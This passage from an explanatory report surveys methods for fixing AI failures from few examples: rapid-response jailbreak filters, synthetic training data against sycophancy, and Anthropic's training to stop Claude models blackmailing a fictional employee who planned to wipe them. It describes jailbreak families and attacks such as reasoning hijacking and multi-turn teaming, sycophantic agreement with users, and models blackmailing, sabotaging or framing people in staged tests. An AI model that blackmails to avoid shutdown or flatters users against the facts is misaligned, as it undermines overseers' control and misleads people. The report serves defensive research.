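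The 240-fold figure is imprecise. One family never worked on GPT-4o, which left 17 combinations of family and model, or about 1,700 test attempts. Even if every attempt had succeeded before the repair, a 240-fold cut would leave only about seven successes. A few more or fewer would change the factor greatly, so the safest conclusion is that the filter stopped nearly all attacks from the original families.

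All five defenses made the system refuse more WildChat messages, and the fine-tuned filter raised refusals least. However, the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter probably did well partly because it had adapted to that collection.

The test also provides little evidence about harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as a novelist's request for a scene about a forger or a puzzle fan's coded message. The training set had no such prompts, and in the experiment by Xue and colleagues they reduced over-refusal far more than ordinary harmless instructions did.

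### Copies against imitations

In the most informative experiment, Peng and colleagues again started from one observed attack per family and made between 0 and 1,000 attempts to imitate it. When they had fewer than 1,000, they repeated the examples to keep the training set the same size, so with no imitations the filter trained on about a thousand identical copies of each attack.

The attack success rate, averaged over original and altered families, was 12% with copies alone and about 1.3% with the most imitations. Since the number of training prompts was the same, the improvement came from their variety. Imitations also roughly halved the success rate for the text patterns and the similarity classifier. The added reminder barely improved with imitations, although it had outperformed both the fine-tuned filter and the text patterns when there were only copies.

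Training on the same prompt a thousand times may do some damage of its own, so 12% may overstate the failure rate of a filter trained briefly on a single example. A larger uncertainty is which differences among the imitations mattered, because they varied both the harmful request and the wording, and no experiment separated the two. A run with a thousand imitations that all made the same request would have shown how much varying the request contributed.

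The altered families account for most of what remained. Let A be the success rate on the original families before the repair and B the rate on the altered ones. Peng and colleagues report average cuts of 99.6% and 93.6%, which are factors of about 250 and 15.6. If both test sets count equally in the average of 1.3%, then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A}{250} + \frac{B}{15.6}\right) \approx 0.013$$

A must lie between 0 and 100%, so B must lie between about 34% and 41%. After the repair, 2.2% to 2.6% of the altered attacks still worked, and these successes made up at least five sixths of those remaining. The estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over several models, but it suggests that further progress depends almost entirely on stopping altered attacks.

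Peng and colleagues tried generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (weights). Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, but some stronger generators did worse than weaker ones. The other defenses improved little with stronger generators.

The researchers suggest that the variety of a generator's output may matter, as may its similarity to the model that wrote the original attacks, and that some generators' safety training is harder to get around. Their test of general ability, a knowledge test, measures none of these. The choice of generator made little difference compared with the ninefold gain from more imitations.

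### What a filter leaves unchanged

The repair changed only the filter, so an attack that gets past it reaches a model that is as easy to jailbreak as before. A new filter is quick to train and cannot damage the model's other abilities, but it works only for failures that blocking a prompt can prevent. A filter would not help the leap-year chatbot, because a user who doubts a correct answer has done nothing that calls for blocking. That repair has to change how the chatbot replies.

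The altered attacks were also set in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep revising a blocked prompt until it gets past the filter. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how a rapid response system works may design attacks around it. Their 15-fold cut therefore measures how well the fix carries over to nearby variants and probably overstates the protection against someone who keeps trying.

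The approach also assumes that developers notice a new jailbreak quickly. In the benchmark, a judge finds harmful answers after the model has sent them, so the first ones always reach the attacker. Peng and colleagues consider this tolerable when an attacker needs long and repeated help to do harm, but not when a single answer could cause serious damage.

### Rapid response in deployed systems

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the method in 2025 for the filters it introduced with Claude Opus 4. These filters read the model's answers as well as the user's prompts, and at first they covered only biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists imitation of observed attacks as one way to strengthen the filters within days or weeks of a new jailbreak, but notes that the method works less well on attacks that differ in kind from the observed ones.

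The company also tested the method on attacks written by people (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025). It took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier project in which outside testers had tried to break its filters, and split them by date. With training on imitations of the earlier half, the attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This test is more realistic than the altered families in RapidResponseBench, because the researchers did not decide how the later attacks would differ. But all the prompts came from one project, and many of the later ones may have been refinements of earlier ideas. Anthropic could also draw on thousands of earlier prompts, while Peng and colleagues had one per family. And since the company reused old prompts, the testers could not adapt to the retrained filter.

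Training a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The new filter also raised more false alarms. It wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thinks that generating harmless examples of advanced biology as benign counterparts would probably help.

It is uncertain how much one fix helps against the next attack. Anthropic expects its filters to become more robust as fixes accumulate because, in its experience, training against one category of jailbreak can also help against categories the filter has not seen. But *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that new jailbreaks often differ substantially from old ones and that detectors do worse on them, so it proposes updating the detector continuously.

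*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version of Anthropic's filters. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. That result is for the whole system, so it does not separate the effect of rapid fixes from that of the original training.

In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, repeatedly attacked its safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025, and that OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI addressed some by training its filters further and others by changing the product's software or how it enforced its rules.

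Here the attackers tried to break each repaired version, a test that RapidResponseBench does not include. UK AISI reported that, by the end, developing an attack that worked across the whole subject took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. However, OpenAI published no success rates and did not say whether it had generated imitations of the reported attacks.

On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers reported a single jailbreak that got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It judged the reported behavior minor because several weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it still trained a new filter.

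Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it shows success on the lower steps of the ladder of tests. Anthropic gave no figure for altered versions and did not describe the training data. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 by June 30.

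Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms. Part of the drop came from a change in what the filter is supposed to block, because the next version, Fable 5.1, is now allowed to search for software flaws. The biology filters had also been too strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system switched to a weaker model after a biology question about 85% less often.

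Anthropic allows one to ten days to fix a jailbreak by adjusting its filters, but weeks to months when the attack exposes a fundamental weakness and requires a new defense. Its draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, published after Fable 5's return, lists the lack of a near-term fix as a reason to raise the rating.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the weakness and tests again. It also runs a large automated search for new kinds of attack. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarized OpenAI's documentation, UK AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. If the summary is accurate, the fixes blocked the reported attacks but not the wider class they belong to.

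OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was much more resistant to jailbreaks, and linked the improvement to new safety training. Filters can still be the quicker fix, but this training changes the model itself, which Peng and colleagues did not do.

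## One sycophantic answer expanded into categories of prompts

To repair the leap-year chatbot, a developer has to retrain it on conversations in which the user is wrong and the reply stays correct. In 2023, one group did this by filling a fixed template with claims from public data sets. Another group used a program in 2026 that starts from one bad answer and proposes other kinds of prompt that may cause the same failure. The second group also trained its own model on the first group's data, which made the model worse.

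### A template filled with labeled data

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) first asked Flan-PaLM, a set of Google models with 8 billion to 540 billion weights, questions with no right answer about politics, philosophy and language research. Each question came with a short biography that revealed the user's view. Larger models repeated that view more often than smaller ones, and earlier training to follow instructions had increased this tendency.

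Their second test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, every model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When a user claiming to be a mathematics professor agreed with the sum, the same models tended to agree too.

The researchers built the training data from 17 public collections of labeled text, including SNLI and MultiNLI. For example, a film review labeled "positive sentiment" can become the true claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, or the false claim that it is not. A program then put the claim into a fixed template in which a professor with a doctorate in linguistics gives a name, age and university, agrees or disagrees with the claim, and asks whether the model agrees. The model picks option A or B, and the right choice depends only on whether the claim is true.

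The program chose the user's opinion at random, so the user was right in about half of the examples. Training should therefore teach the model to give the opinion no weight. Joshi and He's linear model also gave no weight to the unedited clues, but here ignoring the opinion was the aim. This may go too far, since real users are often right about their own field, which makes their opinions useful evidence.

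The template can combine the collections' roughly 1.7 million labeled items with 10,000 names, 61 ages, 100 pairs of universities and random choices for the claim, the opinion and the order of the options, which gives about 850 trillion possible prompts. But nearly all of this variety is in details that should not affect the answer. The pressure always comes from an expert's stated opinion, and the question always has two options. No user objects to an answer the model has already given, unlike the user in the leap-year example.

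### Removing claims the model does not know

A model cannot learn to put facts above the user's opinion if it does not know the facts. Wei and colleagues therefore took 100,000 prompts, removed the user's opinion from each, and asked the model to answer. They dropped every prompt the model answered incorrectly, so each model had its own training set.

This filter removes only some of the unknown claims, because a model that guesses between two options is right half of the time. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share k of the claims and guesses the rest. The filter keeps k + (1 − k)/2 of all claims, and the share of guesses among those it keeps is

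$$\frac{(1-k)/2}{k+(1-k)/2} = \frac{1-k}{1+k}$$

The share of guesses falls from 20% to 11% for a model that knows 80% of the answers, but only from 95% to 90% for a model that knows 5%. The smallest Flan-PaLM model was close to the second case because it barely beat random guessing on the claims.

The filter mattered for the larger models. One model with 62 billion weights rejected almost all the false sums despite the user's opinion when the filter was used, but behaved erratically without it.

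### What the template fixed

Wei and colleagues mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained each model for 1,000 steps. The larger models became almost perfect on the false sums, although the training data contained no arithmetic. The models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on the questions without a right answer. Scores on two broad tests of ability changed no more than they would have with continued ordinary training.

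The smallest model got worse and agreed with the false sums every time. This fits the calculation above, since its filtered training set consisted mostly of lucky guesses.

The gains were also largest where the test looked like the training data. Wei and colleagues note that the false sums and the questions on language research resemble their template, and that sycophancy fell less on the philosophy and politics questions, which use a different layout. The right answer in the false-sum test is always to disagree, so a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score. Wei and colleagues did not test true sums, because the models could not reliably recognize them as true even without a user's opinion.

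Later attempts with the same method gave very different results. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied it to SmolLM, a small open model, and cut sycophancy from 24% to 1% on 100 test questions from the same collection as the training questions. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested whether models go along with mathematical problems built on a false premise. Training on altered problems lowered sycophancy in Qwen3-4B only from 55.6% to 51.0%. The trained model noticed false premises more often, but it often failed to work out what the correct problem should have been.

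### From one bad answer to more than 50 categories

Zhang and colleagues designed A3, the automated repair system mentioned earlier, to choose the categories of training prompt as well as to write the prompts. Its unit is a *hypothesis*, a description of one category of prompts that should trigger the failure. The program builds its data in five steps:

1. A model reads the one observed failure and writes a first hypothesis about why the prompt worked.
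2. The program proposes new hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an existing one. A change can concern the topic or the structure of the prompt.
3. For each hypothesis, Bloom, a tool that Anthropic built for generating tests, writes 20 harmful prompts. The program then replaces the harmful element in these to make 20 benign counterparts.
4. The program records how often the model fails on the harmful prompts and how often it is too defensive on the benign ones.
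5. It uses these rates, with sample prompts from all earlier hypotheses, to propose the next batch.

For the leap-year chatbot, the first hypothesis might be that it gives in when a user doubts a correct fact without giving a reason. In one variation, the user would claim to teach the subject. In another, the user would dispute a calculation instead of a fact. If the chatbot gave in to 14 of 20 claimed teachers but only 1 of 20 anonymous users, it would make sense for the program to try claimed doctors and engineers next.

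The limit of two changes keeps each new category close to one the program has already measured. On the earlier grid of 5 topics, 4 kinds of pressure and 3 formats, 35 of the other 59 combinations are within two changes of the seed. The remaining 24 differ from it in all three ways, so they need a second step. Unlike the grid, the program can also add an axis that nobody listed in advance.

However, the failure rates that guide it are rough estimates. If a model fails on 6 of 20 prompts, its true failure rate in that category could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, so some categories will look more promising than they are.

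Zhang and colleagues ran ten rounds with five or six new hypotheses in each, which gives 50 to 60 categories, roughly 1,100 harmful prompts and as many benign ones. In the jailbreak study, Peng and colleagues made about the same number of prompts from each seed, but the prompts from a given seed all imitated one attack strategy.

A3 combines scenario generation with a search for failures, but it searches before any retraining. It finds weaknesses in the original model and does not look for failures that remain after retraining.

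In the sycophancy data, most harmful prompts are conversations in which the user rejects the model's correct answer. In the benign counterparts, the user rightly objects to a wrong first answer. The questions about 1900 and 2000 show the same two cases. Wei and colleagues took their correct answers from existing labeled data, whereas A3 relies on the language model that writes each conversation to determine which side is right. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also receives the expected behavior with each prompt. That makes judging easier, but an error by the generator could pass into both the training data and the scores.

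### Which part of the data tests new categories

A3 puts 70% of its data into training, 20% into validation and 10% into an out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The training and validation prompts come from the same categories, so a category such as "a claimed teacher disputes a fact" would have prompts in both sets. A good validation score therefore shows that the model handles new prompts from familiar categories.

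The OOD set consists of entire categories that the program kept out of training, for instance the most complicated ones or those least like the rest. With 55 categories, the set would contain five or six of them, with about 110 harmful prompts in total. Only this set tests whether the fix extends to a new category.

Zhang and colleagues chose the best versions of each model by their validation scores and then reported their out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, so the OOD set did not influence the choice. But many OOD categories probably closely resemble a training category, because each hypothesis starts from an earlier one and differs from it by at most two changes.

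One of their results suggests that the OOD categories, though meant to be more distant, were not always the harder test. For *nesting jailbreaks*, which combine several simple jailbreak tricks in one prompt, Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler method for comparison. They had Bloom write ten times as many prompts as needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst answers, rewrote those answers and trained the model on them. The repaired model failed on 19% of the validation prompts and 12.7% of the OOD prompts. It also wrongly refused 8.3% of the benign validation prompts but only 0.9% of the benign OOD prompts.

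### Mixing harmful, benign and ordinary examples

The training set has a third part, ordinary tasks unrelated to the failure. If w is the share of each part, the quantity that training drives down is

$$\mathcal{L} = w_h\,\mathcal{L}_{harmful} + w_b\,\mathcal{L}_{benign} + w_o\,\mathcal{L}_{ordinary}, \qquad w_h + w_b + w_o = 1$$

The harmful examples lower the safety failure rate, the benign ones limit over-refusal, and the ordinary ones protect the model's other abilities. Including more of one type leaves less room for the others.

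Zhang and colleagues took the ordinary prompts from DOLCI, a public collection of instructions, and had the target model answer them before the repair. Training on these answers encourages the model to keep its earlier behavior. A3 then ran 30 trials with different mixtures and training settings, adjusting each trial based on the earlier ones. It could also give some hypotheses more weight than others. The training changed a small set of added weights and left the model's original weights unchanged.

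Wei and colleagues had already found that the ordinary data matters. On the false sums, making template prompts 16% of the training data was enough to change the larger models' behavior, but removing the ordinary data entirely changed it again. On the questions without a right answer, sycophancy kept falling as the share of template prompts rose. They recommended mixing a large share of template prompts with a small amount of ordinary data.

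Later recipes differ widely. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) proposed 5,000 examples for models that take spoken input, with three quarters on resisting misleading feedback and one quarter on the opposite case. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for attacks and for the best way to train on them, including the mixture of examples. It selected A3-style training for two of its four models. The table gives approximate shares in percent. The failure is sycophancy in the first three rows and compliance with jailbreaks in the Zheng rows.

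| Recipe | Model should resist | Model should agree or help | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 42 | 42 | 17 |
| *BrokenMath* | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| *Hearing is Believing?* | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Safin-1 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek, rounds 1 and 2 | 65 | 15 | 20 |
| Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek, round 3 | 28 | 52 | 20 |

These numbers do not establish a single best mixture, because the models, failures and training set sizes all differ. ReSI can add benign counterparts or raise their weight when a model starts refusing too much. In the last row, harmless requests made up more than half of DeepSeek's training examples by the third round.

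Leaving out the second column would be risky when training against sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models trained simply to distrust users could reject these corrections. Models trained with a method that rewarded careful reasoning accepted 65% to 80% of them, depending on the model.

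### What A3 achieved

Zhang and colleagues aimed for a safety failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most 1% on tests of general ability, with as few false positives as possible. They mainly repaired Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and treated three failures separately: sycophancy, taking sides on political questions, and nesting jailbreaks.

On the sycophancy OOD set, the repaired model failed on 5.3% of harmful prompts and was too defensive on 1.1% of benign ones. The failure rate slightly misses the 5% goal, but the set has so few prompts that the difference is less than one conversation. Putting 20 selected examples in the model's prompt, without retraining, gave a failure rate of 35%.

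A3 did better than the simpler method on nesting jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues credit both the adaptive choice of categories and the reweighting of examples during training, but the simpler method had neither, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. A3 also did better than random mixtures of its own data, in which 10% to 90% of the generated prompts were harmful. Those mixtures used settings chosen by hand, so A3 again had more than one advantage.

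The gains on outside tests were smaller but clear. Qwen's sycophancy rate fell from 68% to 42% on a test from Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), which had found sycophancy in five leading chatbots on four kinds of open-ended writing task. The score on a test of political neutrality, where higher is better, rose from 45.7% to 70.4%.

The sycophancy repair hardly changed the model's general ability. Its score went from 52.9% to 52.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 31.5% to 33.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each score has a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, so the tests were too small to confirm that the model had lost no more than 1%.

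Llama-3.1-8B was much harder to repair. When Zhang and colleagues trained it with the settings that worked for Qwen and a random mixture, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. A3 protected its abilities by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary tasks and 15% to the failure. Sycophancy then fell by just over 2 points and false positives by 6. The researchers recommend including safety examples in a model's general training instead of adding them after the model is finished.

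The same kind of training examples produced a large improvement in one model and an almost negligible one in the other, so developers with little data may need to search for new settings when they apply a recipe tested on one model to another.

### Why the 2023 data made Qwen worse

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on the data from Wei and colleagues, using the settings and mixing strategy that worked best for A3. The failure rate rose on A3's validation and OOD sets, and performance dropped on the outside sycophancy test. They conclude that A3's data is more comprehensive and generalizes better.

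The difference in format may explain why the repair did not carry over. The template presents a stranger's opinion and a choice between A and B, while A3 tests conversations in which a user rejects the model's earlier answer. A model could learn to ignore the professor in the template without learning to defend its own replies. The format difference would not explain why the model became more sycophantic.

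The comparison also favored A3's data, because the settings were tuned on it. Some of the damage may come from training too hard on repetitive prompts, since Wei and colleagues found that their models gradually became more sycophantic again after 1,000 steps. Model size is a less likely cause. Qwen-2.5-7B is about as large as the smallest Flan-PaLM model, and the smaller SmolLM improved with the same method when the test matched the training data. The training method may matter too. Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for both data sets, whereas in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers propose training methods as well as data.

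A fairer test would search for the best settings separately for each data set, with the same number of trials for each. It would also measure whether adding old data to newer, more varied data helps, which is a more realistic choice for a developer than using the old data alone.

### Why A3 does better on its own tests

The repaired Qwen model failed on 5.3% of A3's OOD prompts but on 42% of the outside sycophancy test. The two percentages measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. The repair did reduce failures on the outside test from 68% to 42%, a relative drop of about 38%. Still, a developer who saw only the 5.3% figure would think the problem was nearly solved.

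Two explanations are likely, and both may be true. A3's categories all come from one observed failure, so its OOD set can include new kinds of user pushback but still omit the forms of sycophancy that appear in open-ended writing tasks. The same program also wrote the training and test prompts, and prompts from one generator tend to share a style. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could have people or a different generator write new prompts for A3's OOD categories. If the failure rate stayed near 5%, the missing categories would be the main problem.

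Zheng and colleagues provide a second outside check, this time on jailbreaks. They applied A3 to four newer models as a comparison for ReSI. They took harmful requests from the training part of the WildJailbreak dataset and tested on its separate test part. They also used two different kinds of attack. H-CoT hijacks the reasoning that a model writes before answering, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to adapt an attack over a conversation of up to seven turns. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after A3. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model fully answered.

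| Model | WildJailbreak | H-CoT | X-Teaming | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.1 → 4.6 | 72 → 40 | 80.5 → 64.2 | 96.0 → 91.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 85.2 → 20.4 | 98 → 76 | 100 → 95.6 | 96.0 → 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.2 → 1.7 | 100 → 20 | 98.7 → 57.2 | 96.4 → 92.4 |
| Safin-1 | 2.1 → 0.7 | 82 → 24 | 64.8 → 58.5 | 88.4 → 84.8 |

Averaged over the four models, A3 removed about 80% of the successful attacks on WildJailbreak, 55% on H-CoT and 20% on X-Teaming. The X-Teaming result is weak partly because the attackers get up to ten plans per request and need only one to work. Ministral's failure rate dropped by about three quarters on WildJailbreak but hardly moved on X-Teaming.

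Every model also refused more harmless requests, by 3.6 to 5.6 points, even though A3 trains on benign counterparts. Ministral lost 4.5 points on the graduate-level science questions and 4.7 on MMLU-Pro. The other three models gained on the science questions and lost at most 1.1 points on MMLU-Pro.

The researchers who reported these figures were promoting a competing system, and they do not explain how closely their version of A3 follows the original. They ran each comparison once, and H-CoT has only 50 requests. The drop from familiar to unfamiliar attacks is still large, and it appears in all four models when measured as the share of successful attacks that A3 removed on WildJailbreak and X-Teaming.

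## Training Claude on scenarios like the blackmail test

The repair by Zhang and colleagues worked much better on prompts from its own generator than on tests from elsewhere. Anthropic ran into the same problem with a more serious failure, in which its Claude models blackmailed people in staged tests. It trained one model on several kinds of data to compare them, and *Teaching Claude Why* explains how the company stopped the blackmail.

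In the blackmail test, a model handles a company's email and is instructed to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the messages that Kyle, a fictional employee, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model could use the affair to threaten him, and according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. In one published excerpt, a model notes that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but goes ahead because its main goal is at stake.

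Two other honeypot evaluations give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Most of the comparisons below used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across the three tests. Anthropic published the scenarios after it finished this model's pretraining (the long first stage of training, on ordinary text), so the model could not have read about them, though it could still have recognized that they were staged.

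### A gap in the safety data

Anthropic mainly blames the blackmail on a gap in its safety data, though the safety training might have rewarded blackmail by accident, or training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. Almost all of the safety data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools and only had to reply. This had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but in the blackmail test the model reads mail, sends messages and decides what to do next. When the researchers ran a scaled-down version of their safety training on a smaller model, the misbehavior rate fell only slightly and soon leveled off.

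Anthropic's researchers think that a model falls back on its pretraining where safety training leaves a gap, and ordinary text includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs, which did not focus on blackmail, also lowered the misbehavior rate. So the model's expectations about AI characters affect its actions. These results are weaker evidence that pretraining caused the blackmail, since training can reduce a behavior without removing its original cause.

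### Good behavior with and without reasons

Anthropic began by training against the test itself. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an assistant could achieve a strong goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival AI. The researchers collected a model's responses and had another model discard those in which the assistant misbehaved. This left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant resisted the temptation. After supervised fine-tuning on them, Sonnet 4 still misbehaved in 15% of runs.

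The researchers then changed how the assistant explained itself by adding instructions to the prompt while the model wrote its responses. They deleted these instructions before training. The best set told the model to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on these responses cut the misbehavior rate to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set.

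Two published excerpts show the difference. Without the extra instructions, an assistant that manages boat repairs weighs safety against delay and takes one sentence to reject sabotaging its rival. With them, an assistant tempted to alter performance data reasons that this would be falsifying records, and plans to document the problem and object through proper channels. Both assistants refuse, but the second assistant's reasons apply to many other situations. The researchers conclude that examples of good reasoning teach more than examples of good actions. However, the second assistant also takes different steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

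### Advising a user with a dilemma

The most efficient data set, which Anthropic calls "difficult advice," was much less like the test. In it, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight asks the assistant what to do. The assistant has no tools and nothing to gain or lose.

In the published example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defenses to act faster against cyberattacks. The rules require human approval for any defensive step that affects more than 10% of the network's capacity, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit. Claude declines to pick a number and says the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid. It asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut power to 47,000 customers. It also suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps immediately and requiring human approval for anything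 that could seriously disrupt service.

Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. If the published example is typical in length, the 3 million tokens are roughly 3,000 conversations. The table gives approximate misbehavior rates, averaged over the three honeypots.

| Data added to Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misbehavior rate |
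|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies, filtered for good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with reasoning about values | 29 million | 3% |
| Larger set of near-copies with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | 1% |

The opening summary of *Teaching Claude Why* says that difficult advice cut the rate to zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%. Anthropic gives this recipe for the data:

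1. Split Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem that has moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review the prompt, with guidance on how to improve it.
5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
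6. Have Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit it better.

The researchers removed steps 4 and 6 in turn to see how much each contributed. Without the final rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19%, compared with 22% for the original model. So training on thousands of varied dilemmas helped little when the answers were weaker, even though the model that wrote them was instructed to follow the constitution.

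Without step 4, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. In step 4, Claude edits the prompts to make them more varied. It is told to avoid repeatedly opening system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation) with "You are", and to include fewer users who introduce themselves by name or give more background than a real person would. These edits barely affected the score, but a score of 1% leaves little room for improvement, and the scenarios already differed in subject beforehand. The edits might matter more on a harder or broader test.

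Anthropic suspects that the data works because it teaches ethical reasoning. In a blackmail test after this training, a model considered five options, including threatening Kyle and telling his superiors about the affair. It rejected both and accepted the shutdown, reasoning that the company's leaders had approved it. One excerpt cannot show that the reasoning caused the choice, but the reasoning resembles the advice data, in which the assistant compares options and respects other people's authority to decide.

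### Why a near-perfect score can be risky

Anthropic also ran its automated alignment assessment, a broader audit that places a model in many simulated situations and scores its behavior. Training on near-copies of the honeypots lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve the model's audit results. The model trained on 3 million tokens of difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, although the researchers used an older version of the assessment.

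A high blackmail rate is a sign that something broader is wrong. Training on near-copies of the test can bring the rate close to zero whether or not the broader problem remains, so the developer loses that warning sign and gains little safety. Anthropic therefore calls the method risky for a failure like blackmail, but considers it sensible for a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak.

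Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the near-copies. Despite its near-zero blackmail rate, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This comparison fits the experiments on Sonnet 4, but it is weaker evidence because Opus 4.5 is a different model and Anthropic had also improved other parts of its safety training.

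Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of a real change because the model was trained on similar scenarios. The later models' scores are better evidence.

### Documents about how Claude should behave

If reasons help, a developer could also teach them directly. Anthropic had Claude write documents that discuss its constitution and trained models on them before the usual chat training. In one experiment, training on a large set of such documents with many positive stories about AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling when the data reached 350 million tokens.

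Ordinary-looking documents, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, worked best. Turning the same content into questions and answers taught the model less. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that training on chats in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach the model to make things up.

To keep the documents varied, Anthropic has Claude name about a hundred types of document, then split each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI. Claude writes several documents for each of the several thousand resulting subtypes. A fresh copy of Claude then edits every draft, and a final scoring step removes documents that do not fit the constitution.

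The drafting prompt forbids common names and lists seven to avoid, including Chen, Sarah and Emily. The ban suggests that the generator kept using the same few names despite thousands of different assignments. Such a ban works only for repetition that someone has noticed, and a repeated pattern of argument would be much harder to spot than a repeated name.

To test whether the benefit would last through further training, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and then ran reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The versions that behaved better before reinforcement learning still behaved better after it. Anthropic also found that the documents, the high-quality chat data and the reinforcement learning tasks each added to the others' effect.

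### Adding tools that the model never needs

Anthropic tested one kind of variety more directly, in the reinforcement learning tasks for the model underlying Claude Sonnet 4. The original tasks covered many topics, but in nearly all of them a user made a harmful request or tried a jailbreak, and the system prompt was short or missing.

The researchers left the users' messages unchanged, added descriptions of tools the model could call, and wrote longer and more varied system prompts. Some of the prompts described situations that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present, so the tasks still did not look like the honeypots.

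Mixing these tasks with the original ones made the model improve faster on the honeypot evaluations. *Teaching Claude Why* says in its summary that the change "substantially reduced" misbehavior, but its results section describes the improvement as "small but significant". The second description is safer to rely on because it accompanies the experiment. The researchers changed the system prompts and the tools together, so it is unclear which mattered. The result does suggest that varying the format can help even when the user requests stay the same, which matches Anthropic's diagnosis that its safety data was too uniform in form. Other groups have since studied how to extend safety data beyond chat.

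### Same examples, different lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the reasons given for a preference by keeping the training examples identical. They gave two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, different documents to read after pretraining. In one set, the model prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable. In the other, it prefers the same cheeses because they are American. Both copies then trained on the same chats, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

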